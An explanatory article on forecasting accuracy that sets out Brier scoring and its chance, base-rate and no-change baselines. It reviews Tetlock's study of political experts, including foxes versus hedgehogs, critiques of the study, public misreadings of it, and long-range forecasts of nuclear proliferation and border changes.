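# Does subject expertise make forecasts more accurate than chance?

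## How forecasts are scored and what "chance" means

Governments, companies and newspapers routinely ask people who know a subject to make predictions about it. Economists forecast growth, political scientists forecast wars and elections, and AI researchers forecast when machines will match people. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested such predictions systematically by asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them against what happened. The best known of these tests is psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which popular accounts often reduce to the claim that experts predict no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

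Whether expertise makes forecasts more accurate depends on the comparison. The same experts could do better than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, worse than a simple rule such as "nothing will change", better than undergraduates, and worse than amateurs who have practised forecasting for years. Before looking at any study, it helps to know how researchers score a forecast, what "chance" scores on the same scale, and who experts are usually compared with.

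### The Brier score

Most of the research uses a measure that Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed for rain forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $x$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - x)^2$$

Researchers average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) over all the questions a person answers. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ if it happens and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ if it does not.

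The squaring looks arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Take a simpler rule, on which the forecaster earns the probability given to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large public forecasting platform, tests that rule on the roll of a fair die. The true chance of a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so earns 0.72 on average. One who says 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. Under the Brier score exaggeration costs something. If an event really has probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score works out to

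$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster controls only $(f-p)^2$, which is smallest when $f = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

Published Brier scores use more than one scale. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, counting "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the yes-or-no score above. Some recent work on AI forecasters converts the score into a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which higher is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and a perfect set of forecasts scores 100. Yes-or-no scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

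### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between wet and dry days. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, Collins calls this kind of forecaster a "fence sitter".

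A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the Brier score along these lines:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

To compute it, we sort a person's forecasts into groups by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. For group $k$, let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts, $f_k$ the stated probability and $\bar{x}_k$ the share of the group's events that happened. Let $\bar{x}$ be the share of all events that happened (the base rate) and $N$ the total number of forecasts.

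- Calibration is $\frac{1}{N}\sum n_k (f_k - \bar{x}_k)^2$, the average squared gap between what the person said and how often it came true. It is a penalty, so zero is best, and "miscalibration" would be the better name.
- Uncertainty is $\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$. It depends only on the events, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen. It falls to zero when all or none do.
- Resolution is $\frac{1}{N}\sum n_k (\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2$. It measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and it is the part of the score that reflects discrimination. Larger is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.

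"Resolution" here is a statistical term, unrelated to the way forecasters say a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known.

Because the resolution term squares its gaps, a person who is consistently and badly wrong also earns a high value. If events called 90% likely almost never happen, the forecasts still sort the events, but in reverse, and the error shows up in the calibration term. The split also works best when all the questions are of one kind. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate makes sense for rainy days but not for "the first answer listed" across elections, epidemics and stock prices. Rewording "Will the government fall?" as "Will the government survive?" leaves the total Brier score unchanged but can change its parts, so the total is more reliable than the parts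 in studies with mixed questions.

### Four baselines

The chance baseline is the score for giving every possible outcome the same probability. On yes-or-no questions, that means always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Tetlock's chimp represents this baseline in practice, although a real dart-thrower who picked "yes" or "no" at random, with full confidence, would do worse, scoring 0.5 on average.

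The base-rate baseline gives each event a probability equal to how often such events happen. The no-change baseline predicts that the present state will continue, so its answer to any question about whether something will change is "no". Trend extrapolation projects the recent rate of change forward, and it suits quantities that move steadily, such as a population or a test score.

These baselines can produce very different scores. Suppose that 12% of the events in a set of questions happen, which is the 25-year rate at which the countries on one list of suspected nuclear proliferators became declared nuclear powers. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Always saying "no" gets a perfect 0 on 88% of the questions and the worst possible score, 1, on the other 12%, for an average of 0.12. Always saying 12% scores $0.12 \times 0.88$, or about 0.106. Someone who knows only that these events are rare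 can therefore cut the chance score of 0.25 by more than half.

An expert with some real knowledge might pick out 20 of 100 such questions as risky, give each of them 40%, and give 5% to the rest. Suppose eight of the 20 risky events happen and four of the other 80 do. The expert is then perfectly calibrated and has put two-thirds of the events that happened into a fifth of the list, which is impressive. The resulting score of 0.086 is much better than chance, but most of the gap comes from knowing that the events are rare, and the improvement over the base-rate baseline is only 0.02. Any claim that experts "beat chance" on rare events should therefore be checked against how a flat "no" would have scored.

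The base-rate baseline has some unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency over the forecast period, which nobody could have known at the start. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore call beating it "a nontrivial achievement" in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A fairer baseline would use the past frequency. In Brier's own example, with rain on three of ten occasions, the perfect-hindsight forecast of 30% scores 0.21, and a forecast of 20% from climate records would score 0.22. The past frequency may be a much worse guide than it is for weather when the record is short or the world is changing.

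Whoever writes the questions also sets the base rate. The proliferation list deliberately left out countries like Iceland and Fiji. If it had been ten times as long, with every added entry as unlikely as Iceland to build a bomb, the base rate would have dropped to about 1.2%, and always saying "no" would have scored about 0.012. Everyone's raw score would have looked very good. Raw scores from different sets of questions are therefore a poor way to compare forecasters.

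### How overconfidence can cancel knowledge

Overconfidence means giving probabilities more extreme than the forecaster's record justifies. Consider a forecaster who faces questions that are even bets on average, picks a side each time with 90% confidence, and is right 70% of the time. This person clearly knows something, since a coin would be right half the time. The score is

$$0.7 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25$$

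which is exactly the score of always saying 50%. Had the same person said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. With 95% confidence it would have been about 0.27, worse than the chimp.

Murphy's formula locates the loss. (For the forecaster who picks sides, the table assumes that half the picks are "yes" and half "no".)

| Forecaster | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
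| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50%, base rate 12% | 0.144 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always "no", base rate 12% | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Always 12%, base rate 12% | 0 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Says 90%, right 70% of the time | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Says 70%, right 70% of the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The overconfident forecaster gains 0.04 for telling the events apart and loses 0.04 for overstating the difference. So an average score at chance level can come from someone who knows nothing or from someone who knows a good deal and exaggerates it. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot add resolution. If the events an adviser rated 90% likely have reliably happened 70% of the time, a client can read the adviser's 90%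 as 70%. But establishing that pattern takes a long record of forecasts, and for most experts nobody has kept one.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which matters for forecasts of rare catastrophes. If an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, even though the first thought the event ten times as likely. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It separates the two forecasts clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 6.9, and its penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite.

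### What makes a question scorable

Forecasts can be scored this way only if everyone can agree on what happened, and much expert commentary does not meet this condition. For example, *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that a claim that something "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

The standard check on a forecasting question is the clairvoyance test. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) say a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know which wheat, how much, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the buying or selling price. The closing price of 10,000 bushels on a named day at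 a named exchange passes. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the software company FutureSearch, includes a more recent example that fails. "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a driverless taxi, and these may come months apart.

Question writers deal with this through resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for settling the question. Good criteria name a source. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a typical example, which asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, as settled by the statistics office's August 13 release. Even precise wording can be insufficient if the data never appear. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts, it found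 one from 1967 that put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. A clairvoyant could have settled it easily, but the people checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only those aged 15 and over. Flawed criteria have altered the apparent results of several forecasting exercises.

Questions come in four main formats, and "chance" means something different in each.

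- A binary question has two answers, yes and no. Chance is 50%.
- A multiple-outcome question has several answers, of which exactly one will be right, such as whether a governing party will lose, keep or strengthen its majority. Chance is one divided by the number of answers, so a third each in this case.
- A numeric question asks for a quantity, such as Germany's growth rate next year. On Metaculus the forecaster draws a curve that shows how likely each value is.
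- A date question asks when something will happen, and forecasters answer it with the same kind of curve over time.

The chance score also changes when there are three possible outcomes. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) states that, on Brier's original scale, equal probabilities on $C$ answers score $(C-1)/C$, or 0.67 for three. Other researchers halve that. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does so for a football match that Brazil wins, where a forecast of a third each on win, draw and loss scores 0.33 and a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% scores a better 0.19. Equal probabilities can therefore score 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 or 0.67, and a reader cannot tell whether a Brier score is good without knowing the number of outcomes and the scale.

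For numbers and dates, the chance baseline spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, so it depends rather arbitrarily on how wide that range is. If the range for German growth ran from −50% to +50%, almost anyone could beat the baseline. A no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation is usually a more informative comparison. Some tournaments instead divide numbers and dates into ordered ranges. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes an "ordered categorical" rule for such questions, which penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

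### The people compared

A domain expert, or specialist, is a person with advanced training or professional work in the subject of the forecast. Every study separates experts from non-experts differently, and usually not very well. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues would have liked a test similar to doctors' board examinations, but they settled for postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and a sense that the topic was central to one's professional identity. They asked participants to classify themselves. In 1988 they used each person's answer to one true-or-false statement about their career, and in 1997 they told people to claim expertise only if they had written about the topic.

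A generalist is an informed forecaster working outside his or her own speciality, such as an expert on the Middle East answering a question about Canada. Tetlock also calls generalists dilettantes, a term that understates their knowledge. Comparing specialists with generalists tests whether knowledge of the particular subject helps. Both groups have plenty of education and general political knowledge, so testing whether those help requires a comparison with laypeople, such as undergraduates or a sample of the public.

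Superforecasters are people selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. Each year, the project placed the top 2% of its volunteers in elite groups. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that 57% of the volunteers had postgraduate training, so most were not typical members of the public.

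Specialists and superforecasters differ in more than subject knowledge. Specialists are chosen for their credentials, while superforecasters are chosen for their measured accuracy and have often had a lot of practice at turning hunches into probabilities. If the superforecasters are more accurate, the result might reflect selection and practice more than the value of subject knowledge. A better test would select the most accurate specialists in the same way, but few fields have the records to do this.

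For a fair comparison, the groups should also answer the same questions at the same time, because later forecasters have seen more news and sports results are easier to predict than rare disasters. When people answer different questions, analysts try to correct for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters with about 500 questions every two weeks, includes an estimate of each question's difficulty in its scores. Individuals should also be compared with individuals, and crowds with crowds. The median or average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because their errors partly cancel, so a crowd of amateurs may beat a single expert because it combines many forecasts.

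## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from the mid-1980s until 2003. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the source of the chimpanzee comparison. In the opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he wrote that good judges of politics should both "get it right" and "think the right way". He measured accuracy by scoring the forecasts, and studied reasoning through side experiments, mainly by checking whether people changed their minds when events proved them wrong.

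The 284 participants commented or advised on political and economic trends as part of their work, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes them as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists who took part anonymously. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

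Collins describes the question format in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, often the status quo, more of something and less of it. For example, participants might judge whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead, though a small side study looked 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants answered questions both inside and outside their own speciality, so the same person could be a specialist on one question and a generalist on another.

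Published totals for the number of predictions differ widely. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361, Gardner and Tetlock say some 28,000, and Tetlock and colleagues, in their 2014 paper on tournaments, say about 29,000. The largest figure most likely counts every probability, while the smaller ones count every question answered. Someone who rates three outcomes has given three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and it fits 28,000 better than 29,000. The smaller totals work out to roughly 100 answered questions per person. There were far fewer separate events than any of these totals, because many people answered the same questions.

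### How the experts scored

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the book, reproduces the book's scores on a single measure of accuracy. Higher scores are better on this measure, which is not the Brier score.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Base rates from the recent past (expansive version) | −0.045 |
| Base rates from the recent past (restrictive version) | −0.025 |
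| Chance baseline | −0.01 |
| Human experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Trend extrapolation, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Trend extrapolation, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |

The models in the last row predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. The experts' lead over chance was only about a seventh of the models' lead over the experts. The experts also beat both rules based on past frequencies, but those rules scored worse than chance, perhaps because the forecast period included the end of the Cold War. The experts tied with the rule that used the true frequencies for that period.

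Tetlock also scored calibration and discrimination separately. The chimp gives every outcome 33%, so it shows no discrimination, but its calibration is nearly unbeatable because exactly one of the three outcomes happens on each question. Anyone who tries to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones risks being less well calibrated than the chimp.

*Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's 2005 New Yorker article and the book's best-known review, hardly makes this clear. Menand wrote that people who spend their lives studying the world are poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys. His evidence, in the full passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria, is that experts did worse than equal probabilities "on the first scale", which is calibration, where the monkeys have this built-in advantage. On the measure in the table, the experts come out slightly ahead, which suggests that they gained a little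 more from telling events apart than they lost through miscalibration.

Accuracy also varied a lot around the average. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that forecasters often did worse on the three-way questions than they would have by giving each outcome an equal probability. In notes on Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, Neward records that experts beat chance most easily on questions one year out and that their accuracy fell towards chance on longer-range questions.

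### Undergraduates, generalists and simple rules

The book includes three comparisons besides the one with chance, and they lead to a different view of how useful expertise is. Popular summaries often mention only the comparison with chance.

Tetlock had psychology majors at Berkeley read short briefings and then make forecasts, and they did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published on Bet On It, that this is the book's only major comparison with laypeople, and that Berkeley students are already a fairly elite group. Someone who knows nothing and admits it gets the chance score, so the students must have made confident forecasts that were often wrong. Part of the experts' advantage may therefore have been knowing when not to make confident forecasts, which is a useful skill but a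 different one from knowing what will happen.

The experts did not forecast more accurately than generalists. They did about as well outside their speciality as inside it, which is the study's most direct evidence on whether subject knowledge helps. Overcoming Bias lists other factors that made no significant difference, including education, years of experience and access to classified information. Better-known experts had a mild tendency to do worse.

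Tetlock concluded that additional knowledge soon stops improving forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock put the turning point near "attentive readers of high-quality news outlets", beyond which doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. The study had no separate group of newspaper readers, and Tetlock treated its generalists as a stand-in. He told Edge (2015) that the benchmark came from a colleague's offhand remark in the late 1980s that the average political expert would be hard-pressed to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. The data support a narrower claim, that specialists did no better than other professionals.

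Armstrong had found some evidence for the same pattern in 1980, when he reviewed about a dozen small studies. Beyond a low threshold, more expertise did not make forecasts more accurate. He called the result the "seersucker theory": suckers will pay for seers however much evidence there is that seers do not exist.

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than trend extrapolation. This is the result that matters most to someone deciding whether to pay for a forecast, because extrapolating is nearly free. Collins notes, however, that participants had little at stake in the survey, probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, and were unlikely to build a model for each one. They also worked alone, which Gardner and Tetlock concede is "hardly the ideal forecasting method". The study therefore measures the quick judgments of individual experts, and a ministry or bank might get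 better forecasts by giving a team a month to work on one question. But television pundits and newspaper columnists also mostly offer quick individual judgments.

### Why knowledge can raise confidence faster than accuracy

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about the book's 2017 edition, Tetlock said its major finding was that experts were overconfident. When they were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

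On yes-or-no questions at even odds, a forecaster with that record scores exactly at chance, as the worked example in the previous section showed. With three outcomes, the same overconfidence worsens the score less. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite 90% and the other two outcomes 5% each, and the favourite wins 70% of the time. On Brier's original scale, the average score is 0.525, against 0.667 for equal probabilities and 0.465 for someone who gives the favourite 70% and splits the rest equally. Overconfidence therefore removes about 30% of the possible advantage over chance. The gap between 90% and 70% probably cannot explain the experts' near-chance average by itself, and many of their less confident forecasts must have carried little information.

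Overconfidence seems to grow with knowledge. According to Collins' summary, subject expertise raised confidence more than accuracy. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, reports that forecasters in general overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, and that specialists did this more than generalists.

Tetlock's explanation starts with how people turn knowledge into probabilities. A specialist asked whether a government will fall may know about a restless general, an unpaid army and a feud over the succession, while a generalist may know only that governments of this kind usually last. Each extra detail makes the fall easier to imagine, and Tetlock argues that people give far more weight to a plausible story of collapse than to how often such collapses have happened. But many governments with restless generals survive. In a passage Collins quotes in *Why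 prediction is pointless*, Tetlock compares this to plane crashes. Investigators can explain a crash well afterwards by pointing to tiredness, bad weather and a garbled radio message, but trying to predict crashes from those causes would fail, because they are present on countless flights that land safely.

Acting on such stories lowers accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the others. If incumbents win 80% of elections, someone who always picks the incumbent is right 80% of the time. A specialist who picks the challenger in a fifth of the races, for reasons that sound good but have no predictive value, is right only 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). Knowledge of the candidates has to be quite informative to make up for that loss.

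Tetlock also tested part of this explanation experimentally. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked some participants how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the simple version of the question added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, because imagining each scenario in detail made it seem likelier. According to LeCompte, this effect was stronger for specialists than for generalists, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios of no change.

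That fits the explanation well, since specialists can fill in a scenario more vividly. The experiment shows only that vivid detail inflates people's probability estimates when they are prompted to imagine it. The evidence that specialists do the same unprompted, and that this explains their overconfidence in the main study, is correlational.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Credentials did not separate good forecasters from bad ones, so Tetlock compared people's backgrounds, political and theoretical beliefs, and styles of reasoning. Reasoning style was most strongly related to accuracy. He called the two ends of the style scale "foxes" and "hedgehogs", after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing".

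Hedgehogs explain events through one favoured theory and are confident in it. They can be free-marketeers, socialists or people who predict environmental collapse. Foxes draw on many ideas, expect exceptions and qualify their claims. Gardner and Tetlock note that hedgehogs more often say "moreover" and foxes more often say "however".

On the scale in the table above, foxes scored 0.015, which is better than chance, and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which is worse. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. The best foxes were nearly as accurate as trend extrapolation, but none came near the statistical models.

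Overcoming Bias also reports that foxes forecast better inside their own speciality than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. If so, subject knowledge helped people who used it to question their own views and hurt those who used it to defend them, and the near-tie between specialists and generalists is an average of these two effects. On this evidence, an employer choosing between two specialists would learn more from how they argue than from their degrees.

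The side experiments suggest how this could happen. Tetlock asked participants how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used with those answers and the person's confidence in their view to calculate how much that confidence should change once the outcome is known. After a forecast failed, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident. After a forecast succeeded, LeCompte reports, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 80%.

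An example shows what this does over time. Suppose a specialist is 80% confident in a theory that a certain regime is fragile. If the theory is right, the regime has a 70% chance of falling within five years, and if it is wrong, 20%. The regime survives. Confidence in the theory should then drop to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.6$$

A typical fox's confidence would drop to about 68%, and a typical hedgehog's to about 76%. If the regime had fallen, confidence should have risen to about 93%, and the hedgehog's would have risen most of the way to that figure.

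If the theory is instead wrong, so that regimes like this one fall only 20% of the time, one such forecast would lower a perfect reasoner's confidence by about 13 percentage points on average, the fox's by about 8 and the hedgehog's by about 1. Foxes adjust too little after both successes and failures, so they still learn, but slowly. Hedgehogs adjust almost fully after successes but very little after failures, so they can keep nearly all their confidence in a false theory through a long run of bad forecasts.

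Some participants defended a failed forecast by saying that it had almost come true, that it was right but early, or that it was the right mistake to make because overestimating a danger is safer than missing it. Tetlock rescored the data with adjustments for these defences, including partial credit for near misses and allowances for difficulty. Near-miss credit helped hedgehogs the most because they had more misses, but only implausibly large adjustments made them as accurate as foxes.

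Hedgehogs forecast much better as a group than individually. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. The fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' errors were large, but extreme optimists and extreme pessimists offset each other. Tschoegl and Armstrong therefore suggest talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then using the average as the forecast and the spread as a measure of risk.

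The fox result warrants caution for two reasons. Tetlock found it by searching through many possible predictors of accuracy, so it needs confirming on new data, even at the 1% significance level that Overcoming Bias reports. He planned to measure the same trait in the later government tournament. Foxes also did badly in the scenario experiment. Their probabilities for the Canadian scenarios added up to 2.09, well above the overall average, and when they adjusted these probabilities to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Being open to many possibilities helped only while people kept some limit on how many they took seriously.

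### Were the questions fair?

Caplan raised the main objection to the study soon after the book came out. In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, he pointed to the rule in the book's methodological appendix that questions had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts find a question dumb when everyone in the field agrees on the answer, so the rule excluded questions the field had already settled. On Caplan's reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about matters they dispute among themselves, and the study had no bearing on their core findings.

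He later added that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Writing the answer options took expertise, because someone had to know that 1.75% and 3.25% were sensible places to divide growth rates. The chimp's random guesses benefited from that knowledge, and would have been very inaccurate if it had to pick from all possible numbers.

This objection to the comparison with chance seems right. On a dumb question, an expert who is certain of the right answer scores 0 on the original Brier scale, while the chimp scores 0.667. If Tetlock had added one dumb question for every real one, the experts' average lead over the chimp would have grown by about 0.33, even though they were no better at predicting disputed events. So the claim that experts barely beat chance depends on which questions Tetlock asked, and it can't be a general measure of expertise.

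The objection is weaker against the other comparisons. Most dumb questions are dumb because the answer is obviously "no change", and trend extrapolation would get those right too. Collins similarly argues that experts should be judged against simple extrapolation and that they do poorly by that standard. Generalists would also get most dumb questions right. The exceptions are questions about what is settled within a field but unknown outside it, such as the points about trade on which economists agree and the public does not. Specialists might well have outperformed generalists on such questions, but the study largely left them out.

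Tetlock has since described the problem as finding questions of middling difficulty. In a later paper on long-range forecasts, he and his colleagues say that asking who will be US president in 25 years makes it too easy for sceptics to win, while asking whether Pakistan is a greater proliferation risk than Iceland makes skill too easy to demonstrate. They thereby concede a good part of Caplan's point, since the choice of questions can settle the result in advance.

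The economist John Cochrane had a different complaint, which Robin Hanson, another economist, describes in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011). Tetlock asked experts what would happen, which Cochrane argued nobody can predict well. He thought hedgehogs were good at conditional forecasts, such as how much revenue a tax rise would bring in. Much of the advice that governments want has this form. It is also much harder to score, because the tax rise may never come, and if it does, nobody sees what revenue would have been without it. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of Cochrane's defences had already been discussed in the book or the symposium on it. Still, nothing in the table above rules out a good record on conditional questions.

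That symposium appeared in the journal *Critical Review* in 2010, five years after the book. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, found the results unsurprising. He describes expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts about a subject, and says that experts' training does not give them a reliable way to turn facts into predictions. In the abstract of his paper, *Judging Judgment*, he argues that certain models do have such a method and have outperformed both experts and rival models. Other contributors drew opposite political lessons. One argued that the tests severely undervalue experts, whose areas of agreement are useful even though politicians prefer to quote the extremes. Another thought that if experts cannot place economic growth within a broad range, nobody should trust them to predict the effects of a policy, which is harder.

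Tetlock replied in "Second thoughts about *Expert Political Judgment*". In later writing and interviews, he has objected mostly to readers who took the book as a reason to ignore experts.

### How readers took the book

Many readers have taken Tetlock's book as evidence against trusting experts. A newspaper-style account reproduced in *the dismal performance* (2010) says that the vast majority of the experts did worse than random chance. During the 2016 referendum campaign on British membership of the European Union, the politician Michael Gove cited the book as grounds for doubting the economists who warned against leaving. Others have read it the opposite way. The journalist Chris Mooney listed it among works defending experts, and Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* attacks him for this, calling the book "a devastating critique of them".

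Tetlock told the podcast 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that Gove's use of the study was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He said that ignoring experts completely was dangerous, though he did not claim that they were bound to be right about Brexit. The study's results support him, because the practical alternative to expert opinion in a referendum is usually lay opinion, and the undergraduates in the study scored far worse than the experts. The study also offered little support for Gove's argument because it did not test forecasts of the effects of a policy like Brexit.

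Tetlock's own popular writing contributed to the misreading. In 2011, Gardner and Tetlock introduced the average expert as "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee", before warning against "populist know-nothingism". In notes on *Superforecasting*, Neward wrote that the average expert does no better than random guessing. Caplan complained as early as 2007 that *Expert Political Judgment* did too little to prevent the misreading, and suggested that Tetlock should have kept repeating that laypeople are far worse.

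In the later paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues write more bluntly that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the study did not show that the experts forecast no better than chance. It did find that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and also simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader or policy and economic indicators. They add that the study could not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because its main questions did not cover that period.

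## Specialists forecasting nuclear proliferation and border changes

A few questions in Tetlock's project covered periods of 10 and 25 years, the last of which ended in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists clearly outperformed generalists on nuclear weapons, which they had not done in the main study, but did no better than generalists on borders.

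The nuclear question was how likely each candidate on a list was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Thirteen people answered it in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and each group judged 21 candidates over 5, 10 and 25 years. Only the 1997 group answered the border question, which was whether territory would change hands through secession, military force or negotiation. It covered 40 cases, such as a break-up of Canada and the dispute between Russia and Ukraine.

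In 1988, four of the 13 respondents said that a good portion of their careers had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 on proliferation, and nine gave themselves those ratings on secession, civil war and boundary disputes. Everyone else counted as a generalist.

Three countries on the nuclear list had declared themselves nuclear powers by 2022. India and Pakistan held tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so the question for India was whether it would openly build an arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, and India was on it only in 1988. The answer was therefore "yes" to five of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%.

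### Scores on the two subjects

The table gives average Brier scores, on which lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.25.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base-rate baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No-change baseline | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Border changes** | | | |
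| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No-change baseline | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

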